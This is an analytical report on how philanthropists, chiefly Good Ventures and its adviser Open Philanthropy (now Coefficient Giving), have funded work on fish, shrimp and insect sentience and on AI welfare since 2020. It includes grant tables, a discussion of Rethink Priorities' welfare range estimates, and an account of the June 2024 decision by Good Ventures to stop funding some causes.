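# How philanthropists have divided money between animal sentience and digital minds since 2020

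## Who gives the money, who receives it, and what counts as each field

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Few people doubt that dogs and pigs have it, but it is less certain that shrimp and insects do, and less certain still that an AI system could. Since 2020 a small group of philanthropists has paid for most of the work on these doubtful cases. Some of their money goes to work on farmed fish and on invertebrates (animals without backbones), chiefly shrimp and insects. Some goes to work on digital minds, which are AI systems or other computer-based systems that have, or might have, experiences or moral status. A being has moral status, or is a "moral patient", if its interests matter for its own sake. Work on whether AI systems have interests, and on how to treat them if they do, is called AI welfare.

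The largest of these donors is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In June 2024 it stopped funding work on invertebrates and declined to fund work on digital minds. In October 2025 it became open to funding work on digital minds. *Digital minds in 2025*, from The Digital Minds Newsletter, relayed this change to people looking for grants. The public notice of the change did not mention invertebrates. Both fields depend on uncertain claims about who can feel, so uncertainty alone does not explain why Good Ventures became open to funding one again but, as far as the notice shows, not the other. Any explanation has to start with who makes the decisions and what the grants fund.

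### The foundation and its adviser

Good Ventures holds the money. It is a private foundation in San Francisco that Tuna and Moskovitz founded in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), finds and investigates charities and recommends grants, which Good Ventures or another entity then awards. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes this arrangement as "outsourced foundation staff".

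Those other entities matter for the counts later in this report. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, a social welfare organisation and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money should go. Most of the staff work for two further bodies, a company and a research nonprofit, neither of which makes grants. Tuna chairs both of their boards and Moskovitz sits on them. The donors are therefore closely tied to their adviser, but the two can disagree. In its June 2024 statement, Good Ventures said that it, and not Open Philanthropy's staff, had decided to leave some causes.

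A published grant is therefore evidence that the staff favoured it and a donor agreed to pay. The lack of a grant is much weaker evidence that the staff didn't favour one, because they may have wanted it but had nobody to pay for it.

Coefficient Giving also relies less on Good Ventures than it used to. In the press release on its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to November. It was also turning its programmes into funds that several donors can join. A Coefficient Giving grant from 2026 may therefore contain no Good Ventures money, and Coefficient Giving may still fund subjects that Good Ventures avoids.

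### The other donors

The Navigation Fund is a private foundation dating from November 2023 and funded by Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, according to the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The fund has given to both farmed animals and digital minds, but Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* records that it has since handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute. McCaleb also co-founded Astera, as his signature on *Sharpening Astera’s focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) shows, so the same donor is behind both organizations.

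Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 that lists AI welfare and animal welfare among its causes. Its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, gives a figure of up to $100 million a year for grants and investments across all its causes. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists investments in two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic.

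Longview Philanthropy is mainly an adviser, as Open Philanthropy was, but it serves many donors and also runs its own funds. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, staff draw up a long list of projects and investigate the best in two stages. They recommend a grant if at least two of them think it exceptional, and their report to the donor includes the strongest case against the grant.

On the animal side, the EA Animal Welfare Fund pools donations, and its managers choose the recipients. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* puts the fund's recommendations to date at over $20 million. In the second half of 2025, $2,482,552 went to 21 grantees, according to EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026).

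Farmed Animal Funders, now called Senterra Funders, is a network of donors who each give at least $250,000 a year to end factory farming. *Farmed Animal Funders sharing our strategy* counted more than 50 members and estimated that together they supply roughly three-quarters of the world's philanthropy for that cause. This is the network's own estimate, and it covers chickens and pigs as well as fish and shrimp.

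### The organisations that receive it

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that started in 2018, has published on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects and has also worked on digital sentience. According to a comment under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, an EA Forum discussion, Good Ventures supported much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals in the 18 months before the foundation withdrew.

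According to EA Funds, the Animal Welfare Fund paid Rethink Priorities to research which causes deserved priority, the research brought farmed shrimp to the fund's attention, and the fund's grants then launched Shrimp Welfare Project. The charity persuades producers to treat shrimp better, for instance by stunning them before slaughter. The fund credits it with commitments from 18 producers, covering 4 billion shrimp. These figures are the fund's count for its own grantee, and producers may not yet have carried out the commitments.

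Fish Welfare Initiative works to improve the lives of farmed fish in Asia, mostly in India. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $650,000 over two years. The grant description is still available in Longterm Wiki's *Fish Welfare Initiative — Fish Welfare in India (2025)*, part of a database that copies Open Philanthropy's grant texts.

Eleos AI Research is the best-known nonprofit devoted only to AI welfare. It does research, runs workshops and tries to influence the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, its page at MATS, a research training programme. In 2025 it carried out an outside assessment of a model's welfare for Anthropic.

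The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University (NYU) belongs to both fields because it studies the consciousness, moral status and legal status of both animals and AI systems. It began as a programme in autumn 2022. Its $6 million endowment dates from May 2024, with $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from what was then Polaris Ventures (Fogel, 2024, *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*).

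### Research, campaigns and field-building

Sentience research is the study of whether a being feels anything and, if so, what. Campaigners and people working to improve farm conditions treat the answer as settled, or settled enough to act on. Campaigners press companies or governments to change how they treat animals. Field-building grants pay for the fellowships, conferences, networks and new organisations that a subject needs before it can produce much research or campaigning. Many grants do not fit neatly into one of these categories.

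Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* describes a fairly clear example of a research grant, $315,500 over two years, awarded in March 2021. The money paid for work on which beings' interests count and how much they count relative to one another. Open Philanthropy hoped the results would help it choose among farm animal grants and set priorities across causes. The closest match on the AI side is a $210,552 grant to the Université de Montréal for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. It supported postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops, according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*.

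In October 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.74 million over three years for Eurogroup for Animals, a federation of European animal charities, to campaign for fish welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Eurogroup for Animals — Fish Welfare (2024)* lists tasks that include EU-level advocacy, help for national member groups and support for corporate reforms. The grant also covered lobbying for more public research on fish welfare, but did not pay for the research itself.

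Animals seem to get more than eight times as much as AI when the Eurogroup grant is compared with the Montréal grant, but only one and a half times as much when the Rethink Priorities grant replaces the Eurogroup one. A few hand-picked grants can't show how a whole portfolio is divided, but they do show how much the ratio can depend on the choice of category. The eightfold gap mostly reflects the cost of running a campaign across a continent. Only the smaller gap helps show how much a funder will pay for research into whether some kind of being can feel.

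The mismatch in these examples reflects a broader difference between the fields. Animal charities can ask for specific changes, such as a stunner, a cage ban or a law. AI welfare has few such demands because nobody has a reliable method for telling whether an AI system is sentient or what would be good for it if it were. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call for applications that closed in July 2026, makes the same point and prefers open-minded inquiry to "advocacy for a particular viewpoint". It also invites tests of practical measures, such as Anthropic's feature that lets a model leave a conversation, which are perhaps the field's closest equivalent to farm improvements. But it names the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. Typical grants are $50,000 to $2 million, so a single award for AI field-building can be as large as the Eurogroup grant but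 pay for very different work.

Some animal grants also fund field-building. Open Philanthropy recommended $268,684 to Rethink Priorities for an effort led by Meghan Barrett to expand animal welfare science. Another award to the same organisation, $468,004 over two years from September 2022, funded both research and field-building. It paid academics to publish on the sentience of poorly understood species and to build a network of researchers, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research*. No published figure divides the sum between the two.

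A grant's stated purpose is a better guide to its field than the programme that funded it. Open Philanthropy filed the moral weight grant under farm animal welfare and the Montréal grant under risks from advanced AI, so adding up grants by programme would group the first with cage-free campaigns and the second with AI safety work.

### What the grant records leave out

The public lists are incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving promises to publish the "vast majority" of its grants, with exceptions where publicity could endanger a grantee or spoil its work. Entries usually appear within a few months of the award, so a list consulted in December 2026 may still lack grants from that autumn. In mid-2025 Coefficient Giving also stopped writing the short summaries that had accompanied most grants, which makes it harder to separate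 research from campaigns just as Good Ventures has returned to digital minds.

Other donors disclose less. Inside Philanthropy noted that several billionaires with online databases of their giving donate through companies and donor-advised funds, so no one can check whether the databases are complete. Longview sends reports on its private funds, including the one for digital sentience, only to donors. The 2025 *Aquatic animal funding recommendations* are fairly open, but even they include an "Anonymous Organization" that works on policy for freshwater animals. Headline totals don't supply the missing detail. Coefficient Giving reported in a November 2025 press release that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014, while its current description of itself says over $7 billion, and neither source includes a breakdown that would let a reader reconcile the two figures.

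Counting multi-year gifts in full in the year they were awarded distorts the yearly figures. The database records the whole Eurogroup grant in October 2023, but the charity had three years to spend it, which comes to about $580,000 a year if spread evenly. The NYU endowment has an even larger effect, making 2024 look like a boom year when counted in full. If the centre draws, say, 4 percent annually, the gift yields $240,000 a year, not much more than the Montréal grant. A chart of awards shows donors' decisions, but estimating what organisations could spend each year requires spreading the money over the term of each grant.

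The same dollar can also appear in several funders' figures. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list the same $315,500 for moral weight research on their websites. Members of Farmed Animal Funders count their own gifts, and the network counts them again in its three-quarters figure. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint funding call by Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, and both the donor and the adviser could report a grant from it. Counting money only when it reaches the organisation that does the work, and leaving out transfers between funders, avoids this double counting.

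General support is even harder to divide by field. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.1 million to Rethink Priorities for its programmes on animal welfare, global health, comparisons between causes, surveys and existential security, along with an institute for AI policy. An equal split would give animals $350,000, but nothing in the grant description suggests that the split was equal. The $6 million NYU endowment is also hard to divide because it supports a single centre for both animals and AI systems. Counting the full amount in each field would overstate the total by $6 million.

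## 2017 to mid-2024: grants widen from fish to shrimp, insects and sentience research

Open Philanthropy started looking for fish welfare grants because of a report on consciousness by one of its researchers. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) tried to work out which kinds of beings deserve moral concern, partly so that the organisation could judge what a grant for chickens or fish was worth. The report, about 140,000 words long, covers only one test of moral patienthood, whether a being has any subjective experience. Muehlhauser left "moral weight", or how much each being's experience matters, for later.

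Muehlhauser was not a specialist, and no existing theory of consciousness satisfied him. He used four rough signs instead: how recently a species shared an ancestor with humans, how closely its brain resembles a human one, how sophisticated its behaviour looks, and how many neurons it has. He wrote down the probabilities that seemed right to him rather than calculating them with a formula, then worked out which factors had influenced him and adjusted the numbers a little. He called them "made-up" and was unsure whether anyone should act on them.

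| Being | Probability that it is conscious | Probability that it is conscious in a way he would care about morally |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 85% | 90% |
| Cow | 75% | 80% |
| Chicken | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit fly | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo (2016) | under 5% | under 5% |

Muehlhauser found no compelling argument for a sharp drop in the probability anywhere among animals with a nervous system, such as between those with a cortex and those without, though he had hoped to find one. That left little reason to treat trout very differently from chickens. Humans also kill many more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap, so Open Philanthropy decided to look for fish grants. He warned that the decision could be a mistake if fish had very little moral weight.

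The argument could extend beyond fish. A 20 percent chance that crabs matter is a quarter of the figure for chickens, but a large enough number of crabs could make up the difference. Muehlhauser's guess about moral weight limited this argument. He suspected that crabs and insects, if conscious at all, might count for several orders of magnitude less than most mammals, though he called this a hunch and said he had barely thought about the subject.

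He reasoned differently about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He could trace much of what the program did and saw nothing that seemed capable of producing consciousness. He still gave it a small probability of being conscious because many scholars hold theories that seem to imply that it is. That figure applies only to AlphaGo, not to AI in general.

### The fish grants

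In November 2017, five months after Muehlhauser's *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017) announced his findings, Open Philanthropy supported the fair-fish international association, a group that studies what farmed fish need. Open Philanthropy's *fair-fish international association — General Support* records a further grant of $630,370 in March 2020. According to Longterm Wiki, the money was to pay for two years of work on welfare profiles of more species, research on new ways to improve fish welfare, and advice to farms that had to meet new certification standards.

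Early funding also went to certification. The Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood farms as sustainable, received a grant for fish standards in March 2018. In April 2023 it received another grant, of $525,000 over two years, to write and introduce welfare standards for farmed aquatic animals, according to Open Philanthropy's *Aquaculture Stewardship Council — Welfare Standards*. Because a certifier already deals with many producers, a single grant can reach farms that a small charity would have to approach one at a time.

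In August 2022, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 over two years to Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity working mostly in India. It said that because farmers raise tens of billions of fish each year, finding promising ways to improve their lives was an important goal for its farm animal team. It did not claim that the charity had already found such a way.

By 2023 the sums were much larger. If Open Philanthropy's whole list of fish grants runs from newest to oldest, as the grants with known dates do, ten grants worth about $7.5 million fall between April 2023 and April 2024. They include $1.9 million to FAI Farms for welfare reforms in fish farming, the $1.7 million Eurogroup for Animals campaign, $647,204 for richer surroundings for sea bass and sea bream, and $384,000 for a portable device that records electrical activity in fish brains. Nearly all of this work assumes that fish can suffer.

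The records give different amounts for one of the ten grants. Good Ventures' *Compassion in World Farming — Farmed Fish Welfare* puts an April 2024 grant to that British charity at $1,322,198, while Open Philanthropy's list has $1,504,198 under the same title. Neither record explains the $182,000 difference, which could reflect a later addition to the grant or a simple error.

### From crabs to shrimp

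The table below lists the main grants from 2020 until June 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding work on invertebrates. It counts each award in full at its award date and omits many smaller fish grants, so its columns don't add up to Open Philanthropy's total spending on any group of animals. The amounts for Queen Mary University of London and for two of the February 2023 awards to Rethink Priorities come from Longterm Wiki's copy of the grants database. The rest are from Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' website.

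| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Kind of being | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2020 | fair-fish international association | $630,370 | Fish | Welfare research, advice to farms |
| Feb 2021 | Crustacean Compassion | $786,830 | Crabs, lobsters and relatives | Campaigning |
| Mar 2021 | Rethink Priorities | $315,500 | All possible moral patients | Research on moral patienthood and weight |
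| Sep 2021 | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | AI systems | Consciousness research |
| Nov 2021 | Mila | $237,931 | AI systems | Consciousness research |
| Jun 2022 | Aquatic Life Institute | $100,000 | Aquatic animals | Research, coalition building |
| Aug 2022 | Fish Welfare Initiative | $250,000 | Fish | Farm improvements |
| Sep 2022 | Shrimp Welfare Project | $300,000 | Shrimp | Farm improvements |
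| Sep 2022 | Rethink Priorities | $468,004 | Poorly understood species | Sentience research, field-building |
| Nov 2022 | Aquatic Life Institute | $150,000 | Aquatic animals | Research, coalition building |
| Feb 2023 | Rethink Priorities | $268,684 | Animals | Field-building |
| Feb 2023 | Rethink Priorities | $15,000 | Farmed animals | Open access for a book on moral weight |
| 2023 | Crustacean Compassion | $863,595 | Crabs, lobsters and relatives | Campaigning |
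| Apr 2023 | Aquaculture Stewardship Council | $525,000 | Farmed aquatic animals | Certification standards |
| Jul 2023 | Queen Mary University of London | $980,926 | Animals | Sentience research |
| Oct 2023 | Eurogroup for Animals | $1,736,622 | Fish | Campaigning |
| Nov 2023 | Shrimp Welfare Project | $2,000,000 | Shrimp | Farm improvements |
| Dec 2023 | Aquatic Life Institute | $550,000 | Aquatic animals | Research, coalition building |
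| Apr 2024 | Compassion in World Farming | $1,322,198 | Fish | Farmed fish welfare |

Crustacean Compassion campaigns in the United Kingdom for better treatment of decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimp. Open Philanthropy gave it £575,000 ($786,830) in February 2021. *Crustacean Compassion — General Support* lists the award under fish welfare, so Open Philanthropy's fish welfare total overstates what fish received by including money for invertebrates. Open Philanthropy later gave the charity another £700,000 over two years.

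Open Philanthropy gave Shrimp Welfare Project, then a new charity, $300,000 in September 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Shrimp Welfare Project General Support* describes a plan to work with shrimp farmers and the companies that buy from them. The next month, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which had helped launch the charity, added $210,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *SWP works with stakeholders to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimps*. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Shrimp Welfare Project — General Support (2023)* lists three uses for it: stunners at major producers, less crowded ponds in South Asia, and efforts to raise the industry's awareness of shrimp welfare.

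Grants to the Aquatic Life Institute, which does research and builds coalitions of groups working on aquatic animals, also grew. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 in June 2022 and $150,000 that November. Good Ventures' *Aquatic Life Institute — General Support (2023)* attributes a further grant of $550,000, made in December 2023, to the funder's interest in fish.

A small first grant made sense because stunning shrimp on a commercial scale was an untested idea for a charity, and $300,000 was a cheap way to find out whether producers would cooperate. The sevenfold increase suggests that Open Philanthropy was pleased with the first grant, although the published description of the second doesn't mention any results from the first.

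Crustaceans still received much less than fish. Shrimp Welfare Project's $2 million and Crustacean Compassion's 2023 grant total $2.9 million, compared with about $7.5 million for fish between April 2023 and April 2024.

Good Ventures also funded work on farmed insects at Rethink Priorities, but no published figure separates that money from funding for the organisation's work on shrimp and other animals. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in an essay on insect farming. It conceded that critics had long used the prospect of insect suffering to make all concern for animals look absurd. It wrote that nobody knew whether insects can suffer, that the answer would probably come too late to stop the industry, and that evidence was growing that at least some insects might suffer.

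That argument is more about timing than about insects. An industry can be much easier to change before companies have built the farms, and a funder who waits for proof may miss that chance. But the argument establishes only that early work has some value. To decide how much to spend on insects when the same money could help chickens, Open Philanthropy needed a way to compare species.

### Paying for research on who can feel

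Most of the research money went to two institutions. Open Philanthropy supported Rethink Priorities in January 2020 and then paid for its work on moral weight and on poorly understood species. The grant for Meghan Barrett's field-building followed in February 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Field-Building*). The same month, Open Philanthropy spent $15,000 to make a book on moral weight free to read (Longterm Wiki, *Rethink Priorities — Moral Weight Book Rights*).

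The largest research award, made in July 2023, gave Queen Mary University of London £760,184 ($980,926) over three years for work on animal sentience by Lars Chittka, who studies bees, and Jonathan Birch, a philosopher. Longterm Wiki's *Queen Mary University of London — Animal Sentience Research* doesn't name any species, so any estimate of the share for insects would be a guess.

Excluding Barrett's field-building grant, these awards and the moral weight grant total about $1.78 million for research on which beings can feel and how much their feelings matter. Shrimp Welfare Project alone received more than that for practical work. Open Philanthropy paid for stunners without waiting for the research, as the order of the grants shows. Crustacean Compassion received its first award a month before the moral weight grant.

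### The welfare range estimates

In January 2023 Rethink Priorities published numerical estimates for the question Muehlhauser had left to intuition. *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) compared 11 farmed species with humans. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states a being can experience, with the human range set at 1. An animal with a range of 0.5 can feel pleasures and pains half as intense as a human's.

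Nobody can measure the intensity of a shrimp's pain directly, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings may motivate an animal, help it learn, or let it weigh different needs, such as food and safety, against each other. If so, animals with more intense feelings might also have certain other abilities, such as reversal learning, in which an animal abandons a behavior that used to bring a reward and switches to another. The team searched the scientific literature for more than 90 such traits.

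Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the traits became numbers. "Likely yes" meant a 75 to 100 percent probability that the species has the trait, and "lean yes" meant 50 to 75 percent. A trait scored zero if the literature had nothing on it. A computer then simulated each species 10,000 times, randomly drawing which traits the species had each time. Eight models converted the traits into a score relative to a human with all of them, generally counting the traits that the team trusted most five times as heavily as the rest. Duffy then adjusted the scores for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, and multiplied each result by the probability that the species is sentient.

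After these adjustments, Rethink Priorities reported median values of 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp, 0.056 for salmon, 0.031 for shrimp (about a tenth of the chicken value) and 0.013 for black soldier flies, a common farmed insect. Muehlhauser's hunch had put crabs and insects several orders of magnitude below most mammals, so the new estimates greatly strengthened the case for helping invertebrates. Rethink Priorities called its estimates "placeholders" to guide decisions until better research existed.

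#### The multiplication

A funder can combine the estimates with animal numbers by multiplying three quantities:

probability of sentience × welfare range if sentient × number of animals

*Shrimp* (Romero Waldhorn and Autric, 2022) estimated how many shrimp people farm and kill for food. According to Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?*, about 230 billion farmed shrimp are alive at any moment, compared with 102.8 billion farmed fish, 85 billion farmed insects and 33.1 billion chickens.

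Duffy gives chickens an average probability of sentience of 0.876. Rethink Priorities had not studied shrimp sentience separately, so Duffy used a distribution for crabs, with an average of 0.434. The published ranges already include these probabilities, so multiplying by them again would count the uncertainty about sentience twice. Dividing Duffy's average ranges, 0.19 for shrimp and 0.326 for chickens, by these probabilities gives a rough range for an animal that is certainly sentient.

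| | Probability of sentience | Range if sentient | Alive on farms | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 0.434 | 0.438 | 230 billion | 43.7 billion |
| Chickens | 0.876 | 0.372 | 33.1 billion | 10.8 billion |

On these figures, the world's farmed shrimp have about four times as much total capacity for feeling as its chickens. Their total equals that of 43.7 billion humans, more than five times the human population. Shrimp are half as likely as chickens to be sentient, but there are seven times as many of them. These totals measure capacity rather than suffering, so a funder choosing between two grants would also have to know how badly the animals live, how far a reform would improve their lives and what it would cost.

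Using Rethink Priorities' medians instead of Duffy's means puts chickens ahead, at 11.0 billion to 7.1 billion for shrimp. The two averages are almost the same for chickens, but for shrimp the mean is more than six times the median because a small number of very high results pull it up. The shrimp estimates run from zero at the 5th percentile to 1.149 at the 95th, and the higher figure would mean that a shrimp can feel more intensely than a human.

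Funders who want to do the most good on average should use the mean, since it accounts for unlikely but important possibilities. But the mean is also the less reliable number here, because it depends on the extreme results of a model in which Duffy had to use another animal's probability of sentience for the shrimp.

If wild-caught animals are included, more shrimp than fish are killed for food even by the median estimates. Faunalytics estimates that 25 trillion wild-caught shrimp are killed for food each year, compared with about 1.5 trillion fish from farms and fisheries combined. But Shrimp Welfare Project works with farms, so the wild-caught figure adds little to the case for its grants.

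#### Are the ranges for small animals too high?

Critics of the method doubt that a shrimp's experience could be nearly as intense as a chicken's. Neuron counts give this doubt some support. Muehlhauser put a chicken at about 221 million neurons and guessed 100,000 for a crab. If capacity for feeling rose in proportion to neurons, and shrimp had about as many as crabs, the world's farmed chickens would have, in total, more than 300 times the capacity for feeling of its farmed shrimp.

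Rethink Priorities replied that neuron counts are a poor guide to intensity when used alone, and that some ways of including them would raise the estimates for invertebrates. It also argued that intuition is unreliable for animals so unlike humans. Human abilities such as language and long-range planning may give people a greater variety of experiences without making each one more intense. The method also already lowered the estimates for little-studied species, because it scored unknown traits as zero. Rethink Priorities accepted that its search had found few negative findings and that the estimates might therefore be too high. It thought a discount of 25 to 50 percent could be reasonable, but not one of 90 percent.

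This is a good answer to someone who merely finds the results strange, but a less convincing defence of the method. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it could not independently check the accuracy of its ranges, and Duffy noted that the spread of results does not include doubt about the approach as a whole. If counting behavioural traits is a poor way to estimate the intensity of pain, the range from zero to 1.149 greatly understates the uncertainty.

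Duffy tested adding the neuron count to the other eight models with equal weight. The median for shrimp barely moved, from 0.031 to 0.029. Adding one very low estimate to eight others can't reduce their average by more than about a ninth. Even giving the neuron count half the weight would only halve the average for shrimp, and would roughly halve the average for chickens too. Shrimp lose their lead only if a funder is nearly certain that the low estimates are right or refuses to average such different models, and much of the disagreement about shrimp stems from that refusal.

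It is unclear how much the estimates influenced grants. Open Philanthropy had paid for research on moral weight in the hope of comparing grants, and its $2 million for Shrimp Welfare Project came ten months after the estimates appeared. But it had already funded both crustacean charities by then, and the description of the $2 million grant mentions stunners and stocking density, not welfare ranges. The number of animals and the prospect of cheap improvements were reason enough for the early grants.

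### AI consciousness in the same years

Open Philanthropy also funded AI consciousness research during this period, on a much smaller scale. It gave $237,931 to Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* dates the award to November 2021 and names Muehlhauser, whose report had led to the fish grants, as the grant investigator.

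The Mila award was one of two grants for the same project, a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The other was $210,552 for the Université de Montréal, which Good Ventures dates to September 2021. Together the two grants come to $448,483. Research on animal sentience and moral weight received about four times as much between 2021 and 2023, and the second Shrimp Welfare Project grant was more than four times as large. AI consciousness was also a minor interest within Open Philanthropy's AI programme. In July 2017 Mila had received $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research, ten times its share of the consciousness project.

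The Sentience Institute, a small American think tank, opened in 2017 with a focus on farmed animals and added artificial sentience in late 2020. It spent $109,825 in 2021 up to late November, nearly nine-tenths of it on research (Ladak, 2021, *2021 End of Year Summary*). No published figures split this spending between animals and AI. By July 2022 the institute had received $80,000 from EA Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Sentience Institute*. That money supported the whole organisation, so it can't be added to the Montréal grants to give a total for AI sentience. No total for the field is available for these years.

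Expected funding had influenced the institute's choice of subject from the beginning. According to Ladak's summary, it chose farmed animals in 2017 because the cause was important, tractable and neglected. When a supporter asked about its later turn to AI, the institute added that its founders had not expected to raise much money for work on artificial sentience. It also said that farmed animals had seemed to need the help more in 2017, when researchers were discussing many useful projects that nobody was carrying out. Other organisations had since taken up that research, while almost nobody was trying to build a field around artificial sentience.

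The explanation came years after the decision, and fundraising was only one of several reasons given. It still suggests that the grant records understate early interest in AI sentience, because an organisation that expects to be turned down may never apply, and the records don't include projects that nobody proposed.

Even after the institute changed its subject, Ladak described it as "highly funding-constrained" and said its mix of animals, AI and social change fell outside what many funders support. One hiring round had drawn 123 applications, including at least five from people the institute would have been delighted to employ, but it could afford to hire only one. A researcher cost about $60,000 a year. For the winter of 2021–22, the institute asked for $90,000 and said it could make good use of $240,000.

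In November 2022 the institute set the same $90,000 target, this time for its work on digital minds. That month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its two largest funders. A year later, when Eleos AI did not yet exist, the target was $150,000, and the institute's remaining projects on factory farming depended on gifts earmarked for them. The full $150,000 would have given the institute less for a year's work on digital minds than Shrimp Welfare Project could spend in two months from its $2 million grant.

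## June 2024: Good Ventures leaves invertebrates and declines digital minds

Shrimp Welfare Project was about seven months into its $2 million grant when Good Ventures decided to stop funding work on shrimp. Good Ventures announced on its blog on 14 June 2024 that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name, and that, by default, it would not take up new causes in the near term.

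The subjects Good Ventures was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, such as farm animal welfare. It generally planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas where it already worked, and it was not closing a whole programme. It had already told the grantees who would be the first to lose funding.

Good Ventures said it had been adding subjects quickly to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, the pace needed to give a fortune away rather than preserve it. Its earlier plans had underestimated how much of its leaders' time and energy each new subject would take. The leaders now wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures said the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work, and acknowledged that Good Ventures was very likely passing up significant chances to do good.

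### Which subjects lost their funding

Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, told the effective altruism community the news and named one subject Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether digital minds might be moral patients. His staff had wanted to explore it as a possible new focus area. Despite the two Montréal grants of 2021, Open Philanthropy had never built a programme around the subject, and the decision prevented it from starting one. Berger asked donors interested in digital minds to contact him.

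He did not name any animals. People came to rely on a commenter's list, which gave no source. It had four entries: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare including farmed shrimp, digital minds, and gene editing. The commenter thought the list was nearly complete for animals but knew less about other fields.

The grantees later confirmed the animal entries. Greig and Behman (2024), in *Rethink Priorities funding needs*, told donors that Good Ventures had decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list by November 2024, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a discussion set up to collect grantees' accounts because information about the cuts was scattered.

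One reader pointed out that a donor who read Berger's post would learn that digital minds needed money, but not that shrimp did. Moskovitz said he was holding back details on purpose because each one gave critics something more to attack. He later said he meant critics within effective altruism, who wanted to argue about exactly where he had drawn the line.

### A donor's decision, not a grantmaker's

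Before June 2024, Good Ventures had turned down almost none of the grants that Open Philanthropy referred to it, according to a reply to lukeprog in the EA Forum discussion *lukeprog's quick takes*. If that is right, the lack of a grant before that month is better evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff preferred than the lack of one since.

Berger described the decision in similar terms. He wrote that Good Ventures had not left Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits, and that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up much of the donors' attention. The decision therefore affected more than the subjects on the commenter's list. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the decision, predicted that a survey of the staff would show they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought that calling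 the change huge was a matter of judgment.

An anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders had also wanted to drop these subjects. The commenter's evidence was a few private conversations that nobody else could check. Berger's post is evidence against this, at least for digital minds, since he was looking for donors to fund the work.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered many of the critics himself. After several of them reduced his position to a fear of bad publicity, he asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

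His main point was that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He spent some energy on almost every cause he funded, and found this harder for causes he had doubts about. When the foundation was expanding, he had not foreseen how this would add up. He wrote that he had gone along with Open Philanthropy's recommendations for a long time, until it became too much.

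Good Ventures has no full-time employees, which may explain how it could run short of attention despite a large advisory staff. It relies on Open Philanthropy and on GiveWell, a charity evaluator. One commenter asked why Tuna and Moskovitz could not delegate the other burdens of funding a field in the same way.

Moskovitz did not think he could hand off responsibility for how his money was spent. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little. He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker that could fund unusual causes. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to separate the grantmaker's decisions from his,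 and he came to agree.

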